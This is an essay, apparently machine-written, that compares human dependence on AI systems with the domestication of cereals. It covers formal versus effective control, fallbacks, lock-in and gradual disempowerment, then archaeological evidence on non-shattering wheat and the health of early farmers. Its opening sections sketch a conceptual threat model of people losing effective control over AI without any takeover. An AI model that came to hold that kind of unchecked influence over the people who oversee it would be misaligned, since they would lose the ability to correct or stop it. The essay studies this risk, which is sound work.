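# Mutual dependence and the gradual loss of human control over AI systems

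## What it means to depend on something and still control it

People and their staple crops depend on each other. Maize cannot maintain its numbers unless people clear land and sow it, and most people would go hungry without a few crop species. This dependence developed over thousands of years, and many archaeologists now think no one planned it. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether people could come to rely on software in a similar way, through many small and sensible steps. People would still own the systems and have the legal right to turn them off at any time, which raises the question of whether they could lose control of them anyway.

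### Formal and effective control

People can keep the right to shut down something they depend on and still lose control of it, if control means more than a right. A government may order a national power grid to shut down, and the operators have the switches to do so. But communications run on electricity, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out. Logistics, finance and emergency services depend on communications, and food and health care depend on logistics. Operators can cut off a district for a few hours, but no government could accept leaving the whole country dark for a month, so the right to do it is of little use to anyone who wants the grid run differently.

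Formal control is the legal right or technical ability to stop or change a system. Effective control is the ability to stop or change it without unbearable losses, and with enough understanding to know when to do so. A country keeps formal control of its electrical grid however much its people rely on it, but its effective control shrinks as outages become more damaging and recovers somewhat when hospitals buy generators.

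Control depends on understanding as much as on cost. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's theory, real authority depends on who has the information. A director who signs whatever a better-informed manager proposes can still refuse, but in practice the manager chooses. Directors have a reason to accept this because, according to Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate with more real authority shows more initiative, although the superior loses some control.

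Sienicki and Sienicki emphasise that an organisation can keep its legal authority over an AI system and its physical access to the machines, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They argue that an off switch is enough when people notice the danger in time, the activity is in components they can reach, and stopping it does not create a greater hazard. Those conditions often hold. For example, an operator can disconnect a model that runs on known hardware and does nothing essential. But once hospitals or banks depend on the model, stopping it is itself hazardous. The remedy is a fallback, meaning a working way to do a task without the AI system that normally does it, together with people who still have the skill to use it. Reliance therefore need not lead to a loss of effective control.

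*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an analysis in the tradition of safety engineering, describes controllers who see that they ought to take a system offline but are unwilling to do it. Some would lose revenue, and others would interrupt a service that people need. The analysis also describes a psychological dependence, in which decision-makers who have staked money and reputation on a project become slow to admit that anything is wrong. This dependence makes it harder for them to stop the system and to judge when they should.

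*Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds two requirements: identifiable people must hold the power to intervene, and they must be able to use it while it can still change the outcome. According to the paper, this power is currently divided. Independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. With power divided this way, people may lack control even if every part of it exists somewhere.

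*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, without specifying a thing to be controlled. On this definition, control comes in degrees, and people can lose it without any AI gaining it. The second point makes a comparison with plants possible. A field of wheat controls nobody, but people who cannot live without the field have fewer goals within their reach.

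### Benefit, dependence and the way back

Mutualism is a relationship in which each of two parties does better than it would if the two had never met. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calls the case in which they never met the no-interaction baseline. Mutual dependence rests on a different comparison, between each party's life now and its life after losing the other. The two are mutually dependent if each would lose much by having to do without the other from now on.

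Neighbours who swap garden vegetables have a mutualism but hardly depend on each other. People can also depend on something that has made them worse off. A farming village might live worse than its foraging ancestors did and still starve if the harvest failed. So being unable to give something up is no evidence that it made people better off.

Dependence can also run one way. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that ran camera traps over 4,000 nights in a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms. The cameras recorded cats only at farms still in use. House cats in their original range need places that people have made, whereas people could manage without cats. With crops, the dependence is mutual. Tens of thousands of plant species are edible, but only 15 supply 90% of human calories, according to the review *Domesticability*.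 Even here the dependence is not quite equal, because a farmer whose barley fails may be able to plant wheat, while barley has no species other than humans to depend on.

Mohseni, following the archaeologist Melinda Zeder, defines domestication as a mutualism in which one partner gains large influence over the other's reproduction and care. Biologists also apply the word to ants that tend fungi, so neither partner has to be human. Other definitions are in use, and Lord and colleagues found 13 newer terms, such as "semidomestic", with 38 definitions in total. They would drop both benefit and influence from the concept and call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside a human-made environment. By that test, bed bugs are probably domestic and horses are not. The test is good for identifying dependence on the non-human side, but it doesn't establish whether people gained anything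 or came to need the other species in return.

The two sides of a relationship can change at very different speeds. An annual cereal produces a new generation every year, while people take two or three decades. Lord and colleagues warn that natural selection in a species as long-lived as ours is extremely difficult to detect over less than 20,000 years, a period that covers the whole history of domestication. In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Spengler, Tang and colleagues count extra production of amylase, an enzyme in saliva that digests starch, as one of the few clear cases of human adaptation to cereals, but Lord and colleagues cite research that dates this selection to hundreds of thousands of years before farming. If human genes changed so little, human dependence must lie mostly in the size of populations and in what people know how to do.

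*Pan-Evo*, a review of evolution and information, raises the possibility that a mutually beneficial arrangement with AI could gradually make people more dependent on it. The review notes that selection on the genes for human brains might take thousands of generations to have much effect. Skills and institutions, however, can change within a few years. AI systems now need people for data and energy, among other things, as *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) observes, but that need could shrink. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a theoretical study, lineages of AI systems may come to depend less on people to restore them. People could then become more dependent on AI systems while the systems become less dependent on people. Mohseni notes that biological mutualisms often break down when one partner stops needing the other, and therefore emphasizes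 alignment, the degree to which an AI system acts for the good of the people it affects, rather than mutual need.

Lock-in is a state that is hard to leave because of changes made since entering it. *What wheat, smartphones, and AI have in common* (Wan, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical band of 15 foragers that takes up farming and grows into a settlement of 50. The surrounding land could feed 15 people on wild food but not 50, so the population growth that farming made possible now makes it hard to stop farming.

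Hysteresis occurs when restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state, because the change reverses at a different threshold from the one that triggered it. Suppose a railway company closes a branch line when traffic falls below 1,000 passengers a day. By the time demand returns to 1,000, the company has sold the track and the station, and rebuilding would be profitable only at 5,000. The cost of rebuilding is the lock-in, and the gap between 1,000 and 5,000 is the hysteresis. Lock-in can exist where no one has measured such a gap, so evidence that leaving is expensive does not by itself establish hysteresis.

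### Did wheat domesticate people?

Crops are a useful comparison for AI because they involve no adversary. Wheat has no plans and cannot resist a farmer who decides not to sow it. Early farmers therefore kept complete formal control over their crops, whatever freedom they lost by depending on them. The history of farming is also long enough to show the outcomes of that dependence, unlike the history of AI.

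The historian Yuval Noah Harari popularized the comparison in his book *Sapiens*. In a passage quoted in Salon's *Did humans domesticate plants, or did they domesticate us?*, he calls the Agricultural Revolution "history's biggest fraud" and says wheat, rice and potatoes "domesticated *Homo sapiens*, rather than vice versa". In a longer extract in The Express Tribune's *So you think you are free?*, he argues that foragers had lived fairly comfortably, but within a couple of thousand years people in many parts of the world did little from dawn to dusk except look after wheat. Meanwhile, wheat went from a local wild grass to one of the most successful plants on earth.

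Before Harari, the archaeologist David Rindos asked in the 1980s whether people or grasses had done the domesticating, and wrote that one might equally well describe the plants as having chosen people to protect and spread them. Spengler and colleagues accept this description as accurate but prefer to say that each organism evolves in response to the other, and that the mutualism sometimes becomes so close that the partners cannot live apart. Harari's version fails under the strict definition in Purugganan's *What is domestication?* (2022), which requires that one species control the fitness of another, its success in surviving and reproducing, in order to gain resources or services. No other species controlled human fitness in that way, so Purugganan doubts that people are domesticated.

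The weakest part of Harari's claim is "rather than vice versa". Farming changed the bodies and genes of cereals far more than it can be shown to have changed those of people. It did change where people lived, how they worked and how many of them there were, so each side altered the other, by different means. Harari's observation about labour still holds, as does the point that a plant with no intentions can end up at the centre of human life.

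Mostly essayists have extended the wheat argument to AI. Wan takes it from wheat to smartphones and then to AI, and an essay in The Prompt Mag starts from the same claim. The investor Chun Xia writes that AI now cultivates people as people once cultivated wheat. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that domestication is a more likely danger than extinction. It compares AI to American freeways, which persist because too many people depend on them, even though there is federal money for removing the most damaging ones. A Gresham College (2026) lecture uses pets as the comparison. Living with AI as a dog lives with people would mean having every need met and growing more dependent, while living as a cat does would mean keeping a way out. These comparisons vividly illustrate the loss of effective control, but Wan and the Mercatus essay argue from resemblance, and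 neither measures how much anyone relies on AI.

Research on domestication and research on AI safety have developed largely separately. Archaeologists and geneticists debate the evidence from grain and bones and the meaning of "domestic", while AI safety researchers study oversight and gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. A few people have connected the two subjects, including Mohseni and the biologist Rainey. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) uses the theory of symbiosis to argue that people and AI devices could come to evolve as a unit if children inherited copies of their parents' algorithms. Mohseni's and Rainey's works are both theoretical. The idea that we can learn something about AI from the history of crops remains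 a hypothesis, and it could fail at several points.

### Four questions for every case

To compare a wheat field with a piece of software without assuming they are alike, we can ask who came to need whom, who bore the burden, who decided, and whether the dependence could be undone.

How much each partner needs the other depends on what it would lose if the other were gone. The answer may differ between one person and a whole population. A single farmer can move to the city and buy bread, but not everyone can do so at once.

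Harm to individuals is easy to miss when a population is growing. Lord and colleagues recount that farming gave people more carbohydrate, but also worse teeth and shortages of vitamins and minerals. Measles most likely came from a cattle virus. A species can multiply while its members fare worse, so the number of people, or of users, doesn't show who was harmed.

To work out who decided to depend on something, we can look for a moment when someone chose the dependence itself and not just the next convenient step. The history of the chicken has no obvious moment like this. Dry rice farming attracted red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, and more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of the human diet. The people who tolerated the birds in their rice were not choosing poultry farming. But even without one big decision, some people may have had more say than others in the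 small ones.

Some dependences can be reversed. Dingoes descend from domestic dogs and now live without people. When people in the Near East settled down during the Natufian period, house mice displaced a wild species around their homes, but the wild species returned when people became more mobile again. How easily people could give up farming is disputed. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argued in *The Dawn of Everything* that people moved freely in and out of it for most of human history. The book's reviewer in *World Literature Today* finds more support for the view that farming is easier to take up than to leave. Both views could be right about different people, since a small band with wild food nearby could return to foraging when the people of a crowded valley could not.

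## How wild cereals became crops that need farmers

When an ear of wild wheat ripens, it breaks at each joint into spikelets, arrow-shaped pieces that hold the grain. Botanists call this breakup shattering. The spikelets drop to the ground and work their way through dead leaves into the soil, where ants and rodents are less likely to eat them. An ear of domesticated wheat stays whole until someone threshes it. That makes harvesting easier, but it leaves the plant with no good way to spread its seeds, so it needs people to collect and sow them. Archaeologists often treat the loss of shattering as the defining mark of a domesticated cereal.

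Charred spikelets preserve the scar where they joined the ear. The scar is smooth if the spikelet dropped off by itself and rough if threshing tore it loose. Archaeologists compare the proportions of smooth and rough scars at sites of different ages to trace how wheat and barley lost the ability to seed themselves. A few rough scars are weak evidence of this loss, because about 10% of the scars in modern wild barley are also rough.

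### From wild stands to sown fields

People ate wild cereals long before anyone farmed. *Evolution and origin of bread wheat* (2022) describes sickle blades and grinding stones from Ohalo II, a camp on the Sea of Galilee occupied about 23,000 years ago, and suggests that people may already have been growing wild wheat. According to *Barley heads east* (2018), people in southwest Asia used wild barley for at least 10,000 years before the non-shattering ear became standard. During that time, barley could reproduce without human help.

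People can cultivate a plant without domesticating it. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014), in *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication*, use "cultivation" for what people do to the soil and the plants, "domestication" for the changes in the plants, and "agriculture" for land use in which growing crops has become the main economic activity. Archaeologists have inferred that people cultivated wild cereals at more than a dozen early sites in the Fertile Crescent, the arc from the Levant through southern Turkey to western Iran.

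Two of these early settlements, Sharara and el-Hemmeh, lie 25 km apart in southern Jordan. In *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026) examined barley and emmer (an early wheat) from both. The scars from between about 9400 and 8700 BC were typical of wild plants, but by 7500 to 7000 BC most of those at el-Hemmeh were typical of domesticated plants.

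Unlike later farmers, the early growers do not seem to have tilled the soil every year. Whitlam and colleagues draw this conclusion from the weeds mixed in with the early grain. Weeds in tilled fields tend to flower over a long season, which helps them recover after the soil is dug up, but these weeds looked more like those of untilled wild stands. The growers may instead have kept grazing animals away and resown the stands from time to time. The weed evidence is thin, with only nine samples from the two sites.

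Archaeologists had also taken large grains as a sign of cultivation, because they thought big seeds do better when tilling buries them deeply. At el-Hemmeh, however, the average barley grain grew only from 2.40 to 2.47 mm across between the two periods, while the ears changed from wild to domesticated forms. Water supply, as indicated by carbon isotopes in the grains, explained about a quarter of the variation in barley grain size there. Whitlam and colleagues propose that plumper grain from wetter ground encouraged people to tend the cereals more closely, which then favoured ears that held on to their grain. If so, wetter conditions that people had not created may have helped to start the mutual dependence between farmers and cereals.

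At Nevalı Çori, in southeast Turkey, wheat was partway through domestication about 10,500 years ago. People there almost certainly grew cereals, according to *Pathways to plant domestication in Southeast Anatolia* (2021). Of 355 undamaged wheat spikelet bases, 243 were wild, 39 were domesticated and 73 were possibly domesticated. If those pieces are typical, between 11% and 32% of the wheat had stopped shattering. The undamaged bases were fewer than one in twenty of the pieces that specialists re-examined, because pounding had damaged most of the rest.

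Non-shattering ears became dominant across the Fertile Crescent only between 7500 and 6300 BC. Fuller and colleagues estimate that the whole change took at least 2,000 to 2,500 years. *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication* (Allaby, Stevens and colleagues, 2017) gives an estimate of about 3,000 years.

### Selection that nobody intended

Non-shattering plants could have spread without anyone wanting them to. Suppose a family harvests a stand of wild barley a little late. The ordinary plants have already dropped much of their grain, so a disproportionate share of the harvest comes from the few plants whose ears stayed whole. If the family sows some of that grain, the next crop will contain slightly more of these plants. Harvesting with sickles could have the same effect. When people change a plant in this way without intending to, it is called unconscious selection.

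Other habits would have worked against it. People who cut the ears green, before they shattered, took grain from both kinds of plant. Shattering plants could reseed themselves in fallow fields, and people who ran short of seed could gather more from the wild. Allaby and colleagues suggest that these habits may have kept early crops partly non-shattering for long periods. Evidence from Cyprus fits the idea that wild seed slowed domestication. Einkorn, another early wheat, evolved larger grains about ten times faster there than on the mainland, perhaps because the island crop was cut off from wild einkorn, although the small number of founding plants could also explain it.

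Rindos asked whether people or grasses had done the domesticating. He built his theory on this kind of selection, reviving ideas of Darwin's. Many archaeologists of the 1980s regarded farming as one of the great human inventions, and they more or less drove Rindos out of academia, according to Spengler and colleagues. Opinion has since moved towards his view. Spengler and colleagues object to the sentence "they domesticated that crop" because its grammar suggests a deliberate act. They prefer to say that the crop evolved domestication traits.

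Early farmers were clearly skilled and deliberate, but this is compatible with unconscious selection. Fuller and colleagues report that the first farmers in Anatolia and Europe manured their cereals, and that farmers in China about 6,000 years ago grew rice in plots less than two metres across, which let them manage soil and water carefully. A farmer can work hard and cleverly for a better harvest this year without foreseeing that the crop will one day be unable to seed itself. The theory would be wrong if people recognised non-shattering plants and chose them for seed, and this is harder to rule out than a conflict with farming skill in general.

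### How strong was the selection?

Suppose the ratio of non-shattering to shattering plants grows by a fraction *s* each year. For non-shattering plants to go from 1% to 99% of the total, this ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so for small *s* the change takes about 9.2/*s* years.

| *s* per year | Years from 1% to 99% | Published estimate of about this size |
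|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 13,100 | Emmer, the lowest value in Fuller and colleagues |
| 0.001 | 9,200 | Rice before 5500 BC, in Allaby and colleagues |
| 0.003 | 3,100 | Rice between 5000 and 4500 BC, in Allaby and colleagues |
| 0.1 | 92 | Einkorn and barley, the highest value in Fuller and colleagues |

Suppose a farmer works a field for 25 years, starting when half the plants shatter. At the low end of this range (*s* = 0.003), the non-shattering share rises to 52%, a change nobody would notice among good and bad harvests. At the high end (*s* = 0.1), it rises to about 92%. The farmer would surely see that and could start helping it along.

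For a change that took 2,000 to 3,000 years, the formula gives an average *s* of 0.003 to 0.005, close to the higher figure for rice. The value of 0.1 for einkorn and barley fits the record less well, because if selection had been that strong throughout, these cereals would have stopped shattering within a century. The mismatch may come from the method, since Fuller and colleagues calculate *s* from the average rate at which a trait changed, and this does not convert neatly into yearly odds.

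A single average also hides changes in pace, so Allaby and colleagues compared pairs of sites. For each pair, they simulated generations of mostly self-fertilising plants and looked for the value of *s* that would turn the older site's proportion of non-shattering ears into the younger site's. They found that selection on wheat and barley was strongest between 8500 and 7500 BC, shortly before non-shattering ears became dominant. The low values are less conclusive because the method links sites in the way that requires the slowest travel and the weakest selection, so it could miss a rapid change in one district.

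The formula also shows why some researchers look for the start of domestication in the last Ice Age. A new mutation starts far below 1%, and rising from one plant in 100,000 to one in 100 adds 2,300 years at *s* = 0.003, or 6,900 at *s* = 0.001. *A re‐evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence* (2018) puts the likely start of selection on Near Eastern cereals more than ten thousand years before domesticated forms appeared. In the genetic study *A haplotype-based evolutionary history of barley domestication* (2025), the lineage that led to domesticated barley begins to separate about 25,000 years ago. But wild populations can also diverge without human influence, so an early split doesn't show that people were already changing the plant.

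### The case for a fast and deliberate change

Before archaeologists had many remains to count, they expected domestication to have been quick. Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies studied wild einkorn around 1990 and concluded that people could have domesticated it in 20 to 200 years. By the formula above, that speed requires an *s* of roughly 0.05 to 0.5.

Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, still defend a rapid and conscious domestication, and they question the scar evidence for a slow one. Emmer has two copies of a gene that makes the ear shatter, one from each of two ancestral species. If a mutation disables one copy, the upper part of the ear shatters and the lower part stays whole, so a single plant can leave both smooth and rough scars. A mixture of scars at a site might therefore reflect the weather or the harvest date rather than a crop halfway to domestication.

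Foragers could also have noticed these half-shattering plants. In 20 years of searching wild emmer in Israel, Peleg and colleagues never found a plant whose ears stayed completely whole, but they did find stands of half-shattering ears, including large ones on Mount Gilboa after a heatwave in April 2021. Such plants can survive in the wild because they still scatter part of their seed. People looking for grain to sow could have taken them home, and a later mutation in the second copy of the gene would have kept the ears whole.

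Peleg and colleagues also argue from peas, lentils and related crops. Most wild legume seeds lie dormant after sowing, so growing them yields little until someone finds a variety that sprouts readily. They infer that people domesticated legumes quickly, perhaps even before cultivating them, and see no reason why cereals from the same region should have taken thousands of years. This does not follow, because people gathered and ate shattering barley for millennia without first needing to find a mutant.

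The argument from half-shattering ears is stronger, but it applies mainly to emmer. In barley, disabling either of two genes keeps the ear whole, although some crosses between varieties produce ears that partly shatter. Barley still moved towards non-shattering over the same long period. Weather and harvest date could change the share of rough scars from year to year, but they do not easily explain a rise that continued for two millennia across a whole region.

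The regional record would look gradual even if each village's crop changed within a century, as long as different villages changed at different times. At el-Hemmeh, about 1,200 years separate the wild cereals from the domesticated ones, so the change there could have been quick. No site yet found in southwest Asia covers the whole process, so the evidence for slow change is strong for the Fertile Crescent as a whole but weaker for any one village in it. The closest thing to a direct test is rice from Tianluoshan in China, where the share of domesticated spikelets rose gradually over 300 to 400 years at one settlement.

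A forager who picked out half-shattering ears was only choosing grain that was easier to collect, so even a fast change would not mean people chose to depend on wheat.

### Repairs that add tasks

Crops came to depend on people before people depended on them. *The Convergent Evolution of Agriculture in Humans and Insects* (Schultz, Gawne and Peregrine, 2021) uses "agriculture" only for large-scale cultivation by farmers who can no longer feed themselves without the crop. By that definition, domestication can come long before agriculture. In eastern North America, people had domesticated several seed crops by 4,000 years ago, but Fuller and colleagues report that they still relied more on wild nuts until after 2,000 years ago. During those two millennia they could probably have given up the crops without going hungry.

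The archaeologist Ian Hodder, in *Human-thing entanglement* (2011), offers an explanation of how people lose that freedom. Tools wear out, walls crack and fields fill with weeds, so people who rely on these things have to look after them, usually with the help of other things that also need looking after. People then depend on things that depend on people, which Hodder calls a double bind. He calls the resulting web of obligations entanglement.

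His evidence comes from Çatalhöyük, a settlement in central Turkey occupied from about 7400 to 6000 BC. He began excavating there in 1993. There was little stone nearby, so people built with sun-dried mud brick. The local clay was rich in smectite, a mineral that swells when wet and shrinks as it dries, and the walls leaned and cracked. The residents propped them up with wooden posts, built neighbouring walls against each other and kept replastering. The excavators found up to 450 thin layers of plaster on one wall. To plaster a wall, people had to dig pits for the right clay, carry it home, spread it with the shoulder blades of cattle and polish it with pebbles.

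Later, the large trees that had supplied the posts disappeared from the area, possibly because people had cut too many. The residents then built thicker walls with bigger bricks made from sandier clay, which was more stable but lay farther away. They began making the bricks at a separate site and carrying them in, which took more planning. The old clay pits filled with water and may have encouraged a vigorous reed to spread. People used the reeds for roofing, but the reeds also crowded out other plants, and the residents would have had to cut them back regularly to keep getting food from the wetlands.

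The leaning walls and layers of plaster are solid evidence that houses needed constant care. The story of the reeds is more speculative, and Hodder presents it that way. It is also hard to infer the total amount of work from a list of tasks, because a new method can save more labour than it adds. The sequence does show that people adopted a series of solutions, each reasonable at the time, that left them with more to maintain.

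Hodder considers domesticated cereals perhaps the best example. Once the ears no longer shattered, people could get more food from each plot, whatever the effect on their health, but they had to clear, plant, weed, harvest, winnow, pound, roast and grind. Some of this work was older than farming, as the grinding stones at Ohalo II show. The new work was mainly in the field and had to be repeated every year. Fuller and colleagues likewise write that domestication may have unintentionally locked people into relying on the species they managed. Modellers have since simulated this process.

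Five years later, Hodder extended the argument to all of human history in a lecture, *The directionality of human evolution* (2016). The first sickles were flint blades set in handles with bitumen. People probably used them to cut reeds before they used them on cereals, and anyone without a sickle could uproot the plants or beat the grain into a basket. A modern combine harvester often costs $400,000 and has over 17,000 parts from all over the world. Hodder argues that people generally mend what they have, because starting again is risky, and that mending brings in still more things. Eventually so much depends on an arrangement that it becomes, in Hodder's words, "impossible to turn back".

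This account can be criticised for making the direction of change look inevitable. Hodder rejects theories of progress, in which history moves towards a goal, and stresses that accidents and conflicts decide which path a society takes. But in his theory accidents affect only the route, and entanglement grows wherever people start, as things break and people fix them. The examples also favour that conclusion, because the wheel, the spinning machine and the sickle all lasted and became more elaborate. A list of things that people abandoned might suggest a different pattern.

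Some of Hodder's own examples suggest that people can leave such arrangements. Residents of Çatalhöyük rebuilt some houses on the same spot up to six times, but they gave up others after a few rebuilds or none and used the plots for rubbish. Cotton growing in the United States was tied to slavery until the Civil War broke the connection, with terrible loss of life. These examples also suggest that the difficulty of leaving varies enormously, and that giving up one house is much easier than giving up building in mud brick.

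The archaeologist Gavin Lucas raises a different difficulty in a published exchange with Hodder, *The symmetries and asymmetries of human–thing relations* (Hodder and Lucas, 2017). He points out that a hammer would not exist without people, while people need it only to make life easier and can often use a rock or a brick instead. The easier a thing is to replace, the less it traps the people who use it. Early farmers without enough wild food nearby could replace wheat only with another crop, such as barley, which they would still have had to sow, weed and thresh.

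## What the skeletons of early farmers show

Early farmers depended on their cereals to survive, and they were probably less healthy, on the whole, than the foragers before them. Most of the evidence comes from bones and teeth, which show signs of some childhood hunger and illness but of few diseases that kill quickly. Researchers have disputed since the early 1990s how much these remains can reveal about the health of the living population.

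### Shorter bodies

Mark Cohen and George Armelagos's *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984) collected studies of 21 societies that had moved from foraging to farming. Health declined in 19 of them, according to *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition* (Mummert, Esche and colleagues, 2011). That paper also reviewed later studies of height from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, most of which found that adults became shorter as people relied more on crops. Armelagos worked on both projects, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

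Height is a useful measure because children who are often hungry or ill tend to grow into shorter adults. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a review, attributes the decline in height to a narrower diet, a higher risk of famine and infections caught in permanent settlements. Mummert and colleagues add crop blights, social inequality and reliance on single crops that lacked essential nutrients.

Genes also affect height, and in Europe farming spread largely with migrants. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* estimates height from ancient DNA and finds that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and the first farmers much less so. The farmers' skeletons might therefore be shorter because of ancestry rather than diet.

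Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two. For each of 167 prehistoric Europeans, they compared the height estimated from limb bones with the height predicted from DNA. Relative to this prediction, people from the Neolithic, when farming began, were on average 3.82 cm shorter than the foragers before them. If the two groups did not differ, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

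That result is fragile, because only 23 of the 167 people lived before farming and the genetic score explained 8% of the variation in height. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, which chance could produce 12% of the time. They consider this adjustment too strong, because ancestry and the genetic score partly measure the same thing, but they still advise caution. The study supports poor childhood health as a likely cause of the farmers' short stature but does not rule out genes.

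The timing is a further difficulty. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues studied 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions for *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (2023), and found that in most regions bodies began to shrink before anyone farmed. In the Levant, men's height began to fall about 20,000 years ago, long before farming, and held steady from about 9,000 years ago. Height in China changed little for thousands of years after people domesticated millet and rice. In South Asia both sexes became shorter over the last 10,000 years, while in northern Europe people grew taller from about 7,000 years ago, possibly because they drank milk. Migration may have caused some of these trends, since the study could not match the skeletons to DNA.

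In the Levant and China, people domesticated local plants over a very long time while continuing to hunt and gather. If bodies changed less there, the harm may have come less from growing crops than from having little else to eat. That would fit the finding that people could cultivate cereals for millennia before depending on them, although Stock and colleagues call their evidence on this point provisional.

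The loss of height was also temporary. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 adults from central and southeast Europe and described a gradual recovery over 6,000 years. In Marciniak and colleagues' sample, Iron Age people were 3.27 cm taller than Neolithic people, relative to the height predicted from their genes. So the farmers' descendants eventually regained the height without giving up farming, but this took about 240 generations.

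### Twelve centuries at Çatalhöyük

*Bioarchaeology of Neolithic Çatalhöyük Reveals Fundamental Transitions in Health, Mobility, and Lifestyle* (Larsen, Knüsel and colleagues, 2019) follows a single community, the mud-brick settlement that Hodder excavated. Most comparisons of foragers and farmers combine people who lived far apart. The study uses 470 complete skeletons and parts of 272 more, most of them from graves under the floors of houses. The settlement's population peaked in the middle period at between 3,500 and 8,000 people.

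| Period | Signs of infection on the surface of bones | Tooth decay, women | Tooth decay, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, 7100–6700 BC | 33% | 10.5% | 9.7% |
| Middle, 6700–6500 BC | 26% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Late, 6500–5950 BC | 19% | 10.4% | 11.0% |

Larsen and colleagues describe a hard life. Almost everyone had grooves in the enamel of their canine teeth, which form when illness or hunger interrupts a child's growth. Houses stood close to latrines, rubbish heaps and animal pens, and the soil contained the eggs of parasites. Of 93 skulls, 25 had healed dents, probably from hard clay balls thrown with slings, and 12 of them had more than one. The shape of the thigh bones indicates that both adults and children walked farther in later centuries, probably because they had to take their sheep to more distant pasture.

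Some findings are less bleak. Children's growth at Çatalhöyük was similar to that of well-nourished children today. *3D enamel profilometry reveals faster growth but similar stress severity* measured the depth of enamel grooves and found them less severe at Çatalhöyük than in the teeth of Ice Age foragers or medieval people. Infection was most common in the early period, when the settlement was still small, so crowding does not explain the whole pattern. Because everyone in the sample farmed, the skeletons cannot show whether the residents' foraging ancestors were healthier.

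### Why more lesions can mean better health

A cemetery contains only people who died, and a disease marks bone only after it has lasted for some time. *The Osteological Paradox* (Wood, Milner and colleagues, 1992) therefore argues that the skeletons with the most signs of illness may belong to the healthier population.

Suppose an infection strikes 50 of the 100 children in each of two villages. In the first village, where food is short, 40 of the 50 die within days, before their bones can react, and the other 10 recover with scars on their bones. In the second, 10 die that quickly and 40 recover with scars. An archaeologist who later examines the skeletons of all 200 people will find scars on 10 from the first village and 40 from the second. The second village will look four times as sick, even though the infection killed a quarter as many children there.

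*Recent progress in bioarchaeology* (Wright and Yoder, 2003) identifies selective mortality and hidden variation in frailty as two problems behind the paradox. Selective mortality means that the ten-year-olds in a cemetery are those who died at ten, so they were probably sicker than the ten-year-olds who lived. Hidden variation in frailty means that some people fall ill more easily than others for reasons that leave no trace. A village whose skeletons show many lesions might therefore have had a lot of disease or just a lot of vulnerable people.

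Ages at death can mislead in a similar way. A growing population has many children, so it has many child burials, and the average age of its dead falls even if nobody's risk of dying has changed. A low average age in a farmers' cemetery is therefore weak evidence that farmers died young.

The objection applies to height too. Vercellotti, Justus and colleagues (2014) point out that a population's adults may be tall because living conditions were harsh, since stunted children who die young never become short adults. This is a serious possibility for foragers. Page and French report in *Reconstructing prehistoric demography* that in recent foraging populations only about 45% to 55% of children commonly survive to age 15. If stunted children died more often among foragers than among farmers, forager adults would look taller without having eaten better.

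The objection does little to weaken the evidence from tooth decay. Decay rarely kills anyone before it makes a hole, so more holes mostly mean more decay, provided that researchers compare adults of similar ages. Larsen and colleagues write that farmers around the world tend to have more decayed teeth than foragers, though some crops do less damage than others. The objection also doesn't apply to the parasite eggs at Çatalhöyük, because they come from the soil and not from the dead. Healed skull injuries appear only in people who survived the blow, so 25 out of 93 is a minimum.

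Bone lesions and enamel grooves are much weaker evidence. Marciniak and colleagues checked 58 skeletons for enamel grooves and two kinds of porous bone on the skull. At least one of these marks appeared in 14 of 18 Neolithic people, but also in 12 of 13 from the Bronze Age, when height had recovered. After accounting for genetics, people with a mark were on average only 0.9 cm shorter than people without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The marks therefore do not simply measure the hardship that stunts growth.

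The decline in height falls somewhere in between. Explaining it away requires assuming that foraging killed more of the weaker children than farming did. Researchers can hardly test that assumption with bones, but they can count illnesses and deaths among living people who are taking up farming.

### Settling down among the Agta

The Agta are an Indigenous people of the northern Philippines who live mainly by fishing and gathering. About 1,000 of them live in the municipality of Palanan, on the island of Luzon. Some move camp often, while others have settled in permanent houses and work in rice fields, mostly on farms owned by non-Agta neighbours.

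For *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion* (2016), Page, Viguier and colleagues tested the blood of 345 Agta and recorded births and deaths. People in more settled camps had more viral infections and intestinal worms, and child mortality was about 63% higher in permanent camps than in temporary ones. But settled women had enough additional births that they still ended up with more surviving children.

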